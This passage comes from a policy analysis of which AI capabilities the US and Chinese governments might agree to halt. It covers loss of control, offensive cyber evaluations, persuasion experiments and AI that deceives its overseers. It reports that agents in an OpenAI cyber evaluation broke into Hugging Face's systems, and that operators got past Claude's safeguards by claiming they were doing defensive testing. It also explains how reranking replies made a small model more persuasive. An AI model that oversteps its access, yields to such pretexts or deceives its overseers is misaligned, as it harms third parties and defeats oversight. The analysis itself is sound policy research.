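Offensive cyber is on every list. Persuasion is on four, including the Chinese one. Only the two lists from the red-lines campaign include battlefield autonomy, partly because the other lists serve different purposes. The EU Code belongs to a law that exempts systems used solely for military purposes, and the Shanghai framework is a guide for developers of general-purpose models. A negotiator who started from the Beijing list would have to argue about only one of the three prized capabilities, while one who started from the Global Call's examples would have to argue about all three.

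### Which entries do both governments only fear?

The rows run roughly from capabilities that neither government seems to want to those that both have reasons to want. Self-replication without permission, power seeking and deceiving overseers are all ways people could lose control of an AI system, and Chinese leaders have publicly said they worry about that. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, quotes President Xi's call in 2026 to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), from China's main AI conference (WAIC), asks governments to ensure that AI always remains under human control.

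Public statements can't settle the matter, however. An earlier edition of the MIRI memo quotes a 2023 speech in which China's ambassador to the United Nations spoke of the need to be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". He also asked countries to ensure that "autonomous machine killing does not occur", but few analysts would conclude that the Chinese army has no interest in autonomous weapons. The better evidence is that neither government has an apparent use for a system that copies itself against orders or misleads the people testing it.

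There is less evidence of American concern about loss of control. Both governments endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which names problems of control as well as deliberate misuse as sources of serious risk, but that was under President Biden. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for research on controlling AI, partly because unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. The Global Call counts Vice President Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, though it does not quote him, and the administration has been publicly hostile to a pause. American officials probably fear an uncontrollable system, but it is less clear that they fear it enough to slow down.

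The shared fear of terrorists acquiring mass-casualty weapons is easier to document. The Action Plan warns that the most powerful models may help people develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI reports a similar warning from Yu Xiaohui, who heads a government-affiliated think tank that helps write China's AI standards. In February 2026, a group of American and Chinese experts called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing biology, in the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA). The statement came from unofficial "Track II" talks, so it binds neither government. But it matches both governments' interests, since a terrorist's pathogen could kill both Americans and Chinese people.

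The Beijing line on weapons goes further than that fear, because it covers help to any actor. The United States and China both have nuclear arsenals, and a government laboratory that used AI to design a better warhead would cross the line. Some Athens participants doubted that even this category was easy. The Future Society's report cites the "strategic value" of offensive chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities as a reason states may not hold back. So the entry passes the mutual-fear test for terrorists and probably for biological weapons, which both countries have renounced by treaty, but it probably fails for nuclear weapon design.

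Offensive cyber, persuasion and battlefield autonomy provisionally belong among the prized capabilities. Self-improvement is a mixed case because, in the arithmetic used earlier, both V, the value of a state's own use, and A, the harm from accidents, are large. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who briefed the Chinese Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI. He added that hurried deployment can give a country a temporary strategic advantage while weakening human oversight. Each government wants faster AI research for that advantage, and each would fall behind if it alone slowed down.

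The lists ban only unsupervised AI improvement. The Beijing scientists forbade it without human "approval and assistance", the Global Call's example forbids it without "explicit human authorization", and the Shanghai framework concerns "uncontrolled" autonomous research. A government could accept any of these wordings and still automate much of its AI research, so the line may win agreement more easily than a ban on cyber tools would. But supervision comes in degrees. Athens participants noted that AI systems already help to train other AI systems, which makes any threshold look arbitrary. They also expected companies and governments to claim that superficial oversight is enough because America must beat China. If an engineer at one laboratory studies each of the ten changes a model proposes in a day, and an engineer at another approves ten thousand, an inspector would find a human signature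 on every change in both laboratories' records.

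## Do both governments want AI for offensive cyber operations?

Every list of triggers that scientists and campaigners have drafted includes offensive cyber capability, so negotiators who started from any of them would soon have to discuss it. By 2026 models could complete a long simulated attack without help, which would have given negotiators a concrete capability to argue about.

### One skill for attack and defence

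An intrusion has several stages. The attacker learns what machines and software the target runs, finds a weakness in them, and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the weakness to gain access. The first machine is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the attacker then moves through the network, gains wider permissions, and finally copies information or damages something. A spy also has to stay unnoticed, perhaps for years. The more of these stages an AI system can complete before a person has to step in, the more autonomous it is.

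Attackers and defenders do the same work to find flaws in software, though defenders do it to fix them. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about is called a zero-day. Writing an exploit can also help defenders, because it shows that a flaw is serious and lets engineers check that their repair works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models' ability to attack networks, has also used them to look for faults in its own cloud systems, as it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*.

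After someone finds a software flaw, defenders have to repair every copy of the software, but an attacker needs only one machine without the repair. The discovery can therefore help attackers for weeks or months, even if it helps defenders in the end.

Developers cannot train a model to find software flaws for repair without also teaching it to find them for attack. They can only train it to refuse certain requests and put filters around it. For example, Anthropic's two most capable models of June 2026, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, share the same underlying capabilities, but the company gave Fable more safeguards and sold it to the public, and offered Mythos to selected users. Anyone who holds the version without those extra safeguards has the offensive capability.

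### How testers measure it

The simplest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, succeeded at 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

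Each exercise tests only one skill, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to link many steps together. One of them, "The Last Ones", is a corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

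A month later, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates the systems that run industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had never completed that range. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10 attempts.

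Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate of about 26% to 88%, so luck may explain part of the improvement between April and May.

The ranges are also easier than real networks. They have no active defenders and few of the defensive tools that companies normally use, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with network access, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks, but could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

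Another difficulty for a treaty is deciding when a model "has" the ability. AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and their performance was still rising at that limit. A model that fails a test might therefore succeed if an intelligence agency let it use more tokens. The April and May results also differed because they came from two versions of one model, so a single test during development might miss the version that has the ability.

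The tests are also becoming too easy. AISI measures tasks by how long they take an expert, and tracks the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The longest task in this set takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Once models pass every task, the tests cannot show whether the danger is still growing. AISI is now building cyber ranges with active defences.

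OpenAI's work on its GPT-6 Astra model comes closer to real targets. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it designated Astra as Critical, the first of its models at that level.

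A model meets the cyber threshold if it can, without human intervention, find zero-days and build working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems", meaning ones whose makers have added strong protections. It also meets the threshold if it can devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a general goal.

Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material before. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and exploited two zero-days that were not part of the test. In assessments led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating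 system from an ordinary user's account.

The security company Irregular, which tested Astra with OpenAI's cooperation, is more cautious. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on 226 challenges that use current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. Irregular ran its browser test with the sandbox, the barrier between a web page and the rest of the computer, switched off, whereas OpenAI reports that Astra escaped a sandbox. The two accounts are compatible if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things. A treaty that used either term would have to specify how they differ.

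Irregular also found almost no progress in evasion, the skill of getting past defences, with Astra scoring 52% and its predecessor 51%. AISI's ranges leave out evasion, and espionage depends on it more than most kinds of cybercrime do. Testers have therefore best measured the part of an attack that is easy to detect, which may not be the part that intelligence services value most.

Tests like these also find flaws that could be used as weapons. OpenAI and Irregular both found zero-days in widely used software, and both say they are reporting them to the makers. If American and Chinese inspectors ran such a test together, each government could learn of unpatched flaws in the other's computers. Coe and Vaynman identified this problem in arms control, where an inspection thorough enough to confirm compliance may reveal too much.

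### Washington's demand

In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, had begun using Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, the NSA's parent department, was then trying to cut off Anthropic, which it had labelled a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over which military uses the company would allow. The sources did not make clear what the NSA was doing with the model. Most other organisations with access were searching their own systems for flaws. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access.

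By June, the Financial Times had reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). Two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up the system.

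Another story from June shows how one test can make a government both fear a capability and want it. Senator Mark Warner said that General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke through almost all of our classified systems in hours, not weeks". Kiteworks' *AI Red Teaming*, a security vendor's account, says this was an authorised exercise, although the claim spread as news of a break-in. Nobody has published the results, and the quotation is second-hand. If it is roughly accurate, officials learned that their own networks were exposed and had reason to suspect that other countries' were too.

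The US national cyber strategy of March 2026 openly promises to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations, as quoted in Skadden's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each of the strategy's six pillars mirrors earlier administrations' policies, so this is not only one president's preference.

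In the *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), Rudd told the Senate that Cyber Command was using AI for "collection, detection, exploitation, maneuver, and command and control", and that adversaries "employ AI for similar purposes as we do". The command has asked for $138 million for AI in cyber operations, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that the figure was $5 million the year before. The budget documents cite China's spending on AI as one reason for the increase.

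The new money covers intelligence and defence as well as attack, and it is small beside the $7.7 billion that MeriTalk reports for all cyberspace operations. The government would lose more than this money in a halt. A company, not the NSA, paid for the training run that produced Mythos, and did so for commercial reasons. If frontier training runs stopped, the agency would lose the next model too, and Cyber Command's budget could not replace it.

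### Beijing's demand

Most of the public evidence about Beijing comes from American officials and companies. Rudd told the Senate that China had built a "substantial cyberspace operations force" with help from its technology industry, and that Chinese operators were trying to "burrow into" American infrastructure so that they could attack it in a crisis. His unclassified statement gives no evidence for this, and he was addressing the committee that authorises his command's funds.

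Chinese military writing supports the first part of his account. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, acknowledged that the army had specialised network-warfare forces. In 2024 China made its Cyberspace Force a separate arm of the military. Neither fact shows how much Beijing wants AI for this work, though such a force is probably interested in it.

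The most detailed public case is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The company attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about thirty organisations worldwide, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few decision points in each intrusion.

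The operators had told Claude it was doing defensive testing for a security company, which was believable because that work looks the same as an attack. Claude sometimes invented login details, and it presented public information as a secret discovery. China's foreign ministry said that it was not familiar with the report and that China opposes hacking. Anthropic published few of the technical traces that would let outsiders check its attribution.

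If Anthropic was right, a Chinese service wanted the capability enough to use an American company's product, even though the company could watch what the service did and cut off its access. Such a service would have a strong reason to want an equally good Chinese model.

### What both governments fear

Each government also fears the other having this capability. Rudd described Chinese preparations inside American infrastructure, and in October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's standard time. Both economies depend on networks that their governments cannot fully protect. But this fear tends to make each government want the capability more, because a government that expects its rival to break in wants to find the same flaws first and be able to retaliate with its own cyberattacks.

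Both governments also fear criminals, but neither wants to keep pace with them. Criminals can download open-weight models and remove their safeguards. AISI found that one such model trailed the best restricted models by four to seven months on its cyber tests, compared with a gap of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. This suggests that criminals could have something close to Mythos Preview within a year of its appearance, though they would still need the computing power to run it.

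By the earlier arithmetic, this fear may not be enough for a halt. For cyber, V, the value of a state's own use, includes defence as well as spying. R, the harm from its rival, is also large, but p, the chance that the rival complies, is low, because inspectors cannot count exploits by satellite and a government can plausibly deny an intrusion. A government can reduce part of A, the harm from accidents and third parties, without a halt by controlling who may use the best models. Such controls work only while open-weight models stay behind the best ones. If that gap closed, a halt would look more attractive to both governments.

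### Did any model cross the IDAIS cyber line in 2026?

The red line that the IDAIS scientists set in Beijing in 2024 forbids any system that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing "serious financial losses or equivalent harm". Mythos Preview is the best test case because AISI observed it completing a whole attack.

The line concerns ability, so a model can cross it before anyone is attacked. Whether 3 successes in 10 amount to ability is debatable, but an attacker who can try again does not need a high success rate. At 30% per attempt, four independent attempts would give a 76% chance of at least one success. A defender who notices the first attempt might stop the later ones, but a criminal could target four different companies.

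It is less clear whether Mythos Preview acted autonomously, because AISI's staff told it to attack and gave it network access. If such an order counts as human direction, only a system that attacked on its own initiative would cross the line. But the scientists listed self-replication and power seeking separately, and "autonomously" most naturally means that nobody guides the individual steps. Mythos Preview qualifies on that reading.

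It is still unclear whether the harm would be "serious", because AISI's range is a simulation and the scientists never defined the word. A small company could easily suffer serious losses if it lost control of its whole network. Losses serious for a national economy would probably require attacks on defended networks, which AISI did not test.

Taken literally, the IDAIS line was probably crossed in April 2026, though a reader who wanted proof against defended targets could still have disagreed. That objection became harder to defend in September. Most of OpenAI's published evidence on Astra concerns building exploits, whereas the IDAIS line requires an attack. But Irregular also tested Astra in ten long scenarios that required a complete attack, and it succeeded at least once in nine of them. The IDAIS scientists, who met in London in April, did not declare that any model had crossed their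 line.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. This was the closest any government came to stopping a model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially meant asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that the technique had uncovered only minor, known vulnerabilities, which other companies' models could also find. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders have little besides its account to judge by because the government did not publish the order or its evidence.

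The order did not work like a capability trigger, because it applied to one company while GPT-5.5, which had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on AISI's range, remained widely available. It restricted who could use the models but not training. According to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, it also cut off the UK's AISI while it was evaluating the models. Under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, institutes like AISI would judge whether a model had met the trigger.

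The government relented within about two weeks, as Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the restrictions on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its future models before release. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have ordered any developer to stop training because of a model's cyber abilities.

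OpenAI voluntarily paused some of its training for two weeks while it isolated its training systems, improved its monitoring and raised its standards for the models' behaviour, and it held back its larger runs for longer. One reason was its framework, which requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, even one the company doesn't plan to release. The more immediate reason was that agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

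This was a small-scale conditional halt, and OpenAI itself set the terms for resuming and decided whether it had met them. The terms concerned how safely it could contain the model and did not require it to reduce the model's cyber skill. OpenAI restarted its large run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had reached the Critical level.

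## Do both governments want AI that persuades?

Persuasion here means the ability of an AI system to change what people believe or do, by honest or dishonest means. Its effects vary by degree, whereas a hacking attempt either gets into a network or doesn't. An argument may move someone a few points towards a policy, have no effect or put them off it. Researchers therefore measure persuasion by asking people for their views before and after they talk to a model.

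### What makes a model persuasive

The largest experiments are in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Nearly 77,000 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a set position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after. The average version tested moved opinion by 9.4 points relative to people who had no such conversation.

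Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with ten times more training computation adding about 1.6 points. Post-training mattered more, since two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also did their own post-training, using some 56,000 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model scored highest. With this help Llama 3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, went from about 6 points to 9 and matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

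Instructing models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply instructing them to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, never added more than a point.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. The researchers checked the models' claims with another AI model that could search the web, and its ratings of a sample correlated strongly with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims across all the conversations as accurate. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but changed no more minds. Hackenburg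 and colleagues suspect that errors are a by-product of packing in as many claims as possible.

### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, compared AI with competitive debaters and professional persuaders. It analysed 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether their partner was human. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

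AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. No group of people came close.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

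Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. The lead over coached debaters comes from a separate, later experiment, so that row is not exactly comparable with the others. Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by one point, which could be chance.

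The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to human length and speed. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. So its advantage came mostly from how much material it could present, and any fast, well-informed chatbot can present as much.

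In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by just under 7p, and AI raised it by 21p.

### How much of this would last, or spread?

The researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The 2025 study found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect lasted one month. The two results are compatible if opinions drift back gradually, though the studies used different models and the researchers hadn't preregistered the later follow-up.

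Nobody has shown that these effects add up across a population. Participants were paid survey-takers who spent about 15 minutes in conversation, and most voters won't give a political chatbot that much time. If a campaign got 5% of an electorate to hold such a conversation and the full 12.9-point effect lasted until the vote, average opinion would move by about 0.6 points. If only 1.9 points remained, it would move by 0.1. A campaign that talked to the same people every week might do better, but no one has tested repeated conversations.

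Opinions of candidates may also be harder to shift than opinions of policies. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a companion study in Nature in which more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

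The value of persuasive AI in real politics is uncertain, so a government deciding whether to give it up would not know how much it was losing. Governments have invested in influence before despite similar uncertainty.

### Influence operations on both sides

The best evidence of Chinese interest in AI persuasion is a leak of nearly 400 pages from GoLaxy, a company that a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 2010. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University analysed the documents. According to the university's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025), GoLaxy apparently ran AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan to shape opinion and suppress dissent. The Record reports that GoLaxy's system collects millions of social media posts and other data, builds psychological profiles of the people behind them, and uses generative AI to write messages aimed at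 those people.

In an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), the Vanderbilt researchers wrote that GoLaxy had also profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. They found no sign that it had yet run operations outside the Indo-Pacific. The company denied providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong and Taiwan.

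How far the Chinese state directs this work is less certain. *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (The New York Times, 2025) cites current and former American officials who say Beijing uses such companies to monitor and manipulate public opinion. Defense One (2025) reports that GoLaxy appears to have worked with senior intelligence, Party and military bodies, but that nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. The documents don't show that the campaigns changed anyone's mind. The company's heavy investment in profiles may be misplaced, since the experiments found that tailoring adds little. Profiles could still help an operator choose whom to approach, or make a fake account look convincing.

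AI companies have caught other operators using their products. OpenAI found China-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for the best times to post for engagement and for code to extract profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, according to The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025). The accounts also had it draft internal documents, including an essay on Xi Jinping's teachings. Much of this is office work, which suggests that the operators wanted to save labour more than to persuade people. More recently, Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports, including an Anthropic threat report from September 2026, that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public, which is much closer to what the experiments tested.

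The American military has run covert influence campaigns too. In June 2024 Reuters revealed that during the Covid-19 pandemic the Pentagon had used fake accounts, at least 300 of them on X, to pose as Filipinos and spread doubt about vaccines and other medical aid from China. Interaksyon's *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Philippine reprint of the investigation, says the campaign was meant to counter China's growing influence in the Philippines. Democracy Now! quotes a senior officer who told Reuters that the aim was to "drag China through the mud" and had nothing to do with public health. South China Morning Post's *US military sowed disinformation to undermine trust in Chinese vaccines* quotes a US military text on using information to "manipulate an adversary's perception of reality".

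The vaccine campaign took place before ChatGPT existed, so it is evidence that Washington wanted covert influence, but not that it wanted AI for it. The public evidence that Washington values persuasive AI is weaker than the evidence for cyber, where American commanders have asked Congress for money. But a military that ran hundreds of fake accounts by hand would presumably have a use for software that can run thousands and answer replies.

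### Two different fears

The Chinese Communist Party treats some foreign content as a threat to its rule whether or not the content is true. It blocks most large Western platforms, and its 2023 rules for generative AI require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overturn the political system. GoLaxy's documents present its product as part of the same contest, citing a need to win narrative battles against Western-led information operations, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). From the Party's point of view, an American chatbot that gave Chinese users an accurate and well-argued account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings would be more dangerous than one that told them lies.

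American officials have worried mainly about foreigners who hide their identity, and how much they worry depends on who is in office. The FBI set up its Foreign Influence Task Force in 2017, during President Trump's first term, and his second administration disbanded it in February 2025. Two months later the State Department closed its office for tracking foreign disinformation, which Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused of helping to censor Americans. Many Republicans saw the campaign against disinformation as a danger to free speech at home. Social media companies have also cut back the teams that look for influence operations, which is one reason these operations have become harder to detect, according to a Lawfare discussion of the GoLaxy documents.

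Neither fear gives a government much reason to accept a halt. In the earlier arithmetic, a ban is worth accepting only if A + pR exceeds V. Beijing can already lower R, the harm from its rival's use, by blocking foreign services, so it has less to gain from a ban. The United States lacks this barrier and is more exposed, but its current government has dismantled some of its own defences against foreign influence, which suggests it considers R fairly low. The chance that the rival complies, p, is also low for both because influence campaigns can be hidden or denied. Reporters uncovered the Pentagon's campaign only years later, and a Chinese agency that hires a private company can deny involvement.

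Both governments could have more to fear from the companies that build the models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that if everyone had access to equally persuasive AI, power might pass to its suppliers, who decide which positions their models argue for. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to welcome that, but each can deal with its own companies through domestic law, without a treaty or a halt.

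### Where would the threshold be?

Even if both governments were willing to give up persuasive AI, they would have to decide what level of persuasion should trigger a halt. The most obvious level is persuasion better than that of human experts, which the Global Call for AI Red Lines gives as an example. Models seem to have passed that level already in typed conversation. The experiments that found this began in October 2025, and the models tested included GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in 2024. A treaty with this trigger would require a halt on the day it came into force.

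Negotiators could choose a higher level, but the data show no obvious place to set it. Persuasiveness rises smoothly with scale, and Hackenburg and colleagues predicted that even a hundredfold increase in training computation would add only about 3.2 points. The score also depends heavily on the test. AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues, and was more than twice as large among people who began fairly opposed to a position as among those who already leaned towards it. If a treaty set the limit at 15 points, a developer could keep a model below it by testing on issues where most people had already made up their minds.

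OpenAI's old framework set a very high threshold for persuasion. It reserved the Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone, according to the text Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. Because persuasion wears off and varies between people, a model could do a great deal of harm in an election without coming near that level.

A halt to frontier training runs would also miss the biggest gains in persuasiveness, which came from post-training and instructions. The laptop-sized Llama model caught up with a frontier model without any new frontier training run. Even if both countries stopped those runs, anyone with an existing open model and enough recorded conversations could go on making it more persuasive.

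Developers could not easily remove the ability to persuade from a useful model. Models were persuasive in the experiments because they quickly produced a large amount of relevant information, which is also what people want from a tutor or a search assistant. In the 2026 experiments, people who talked to an AI that had been slowed down rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. The same ability can mislead people or correct their mistakes, since earlier studies have shown AI talking people into conspiracy theories and out of them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no connection with whether participants thought it had lied to them.

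Persuasion tests produce a record of what works on people, which is dangerous in itself, as the results of cyber tests are. The UK's AI Security Institute does not share the transcripts from these experiments, partly because other people could use them to train persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained models this way on their own earlier conversations. Joint American and Chinese testing would therefore give each government data for improving its own propaganda.

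### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added it

OpenAI's 2023 framework listed persuasion as one of four categories of danger, but the company removed it in April 2025. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

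OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It would deal with persuasion through rules on how people use its products, including a ban on manipulating political views, and by investigating influence operations. It didn't say which criterion persuasion failed. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, could find only one technical reason, the requirement that harm be immediate or irremediable. He objected that large-scale persuasion might be impossible to undo once it had begun. An unnamed researcher quoted by Fortune (2025) thought the decision was reasonable because persuasion is vaguer than the other risks and hard to test before release.

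Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework that September. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) define the danger as a model that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. They explained that the company could now base measurements on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. An experiment that Google DeepMind (2026) published in March compares people who talk to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, people who talk to one without such instructions, and people who use no AI.

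The companies disagree less about the danger than these decisions suggest. The April 2026 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the manipulation level "exploratory" and the research behind it "nascent". It recommends only moderate protection against theft of such a model, on the grounds that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. OpenAI gave similar reasons for leaving persuasion out. It has since partly reversed that decision, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four kinds of risk. The EU Code of Practice lists the same four, so European rules may explain the change better than a new view of the danger.

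The difference matters for a halt because the companies would respond differently to a model that crossed the line. OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level in a tracked category until it has specified adequate safeguards, but persuasion is no longer a tracked category. If a Google model reached the manipulation level, the company would need a safety case before releasing it to outsiders. Google's framework does not require one for internal use or further development, so the company could go on training the model.

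## Do states also want AI that deceives its overseers?

A ministry that runs fake accounts abroad wants software that lies convincingly, and so does an army that hopes to mislead an enemy about where it will attack. Both want a system that deceives outsiders for its owner, which is different from one that misleads the engineers who built it or the officials who decide whether it is safe. The deception entry on the IDAIS list covers only misleading "designers or regulators", so a government could accept it and go on deceiving foreigners.

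Governments seem to have no reason to want their own AI to deceive them. In the earlier arithmetic, V, the value of a state's own use, must be close to zero for a targeting system that falsely reports its faults as fixed or a research model that falsifies its experimental results. A, the harm from accidents, could be enormous. A state would therefore gain by giving up the capability whatever its rival did, so the low odds of the rival complying, which count heavily against a cyber ban, would hardly matter. On this reasoning, deception of overseers passes the mutual-fear test and can stay on the list even if negotiators remove cyberattacks.

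A rival's misbehaving weapons endanger neighbouring countries too, even if a government might still like the idea of those systems lying to the rival's generals. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* gives this as an example of a technological leader sharing technology in its own interest. The paper suggests that a state could likewise share techniques that reliably reduce the risk of an AI system copying or improving itself without approval.

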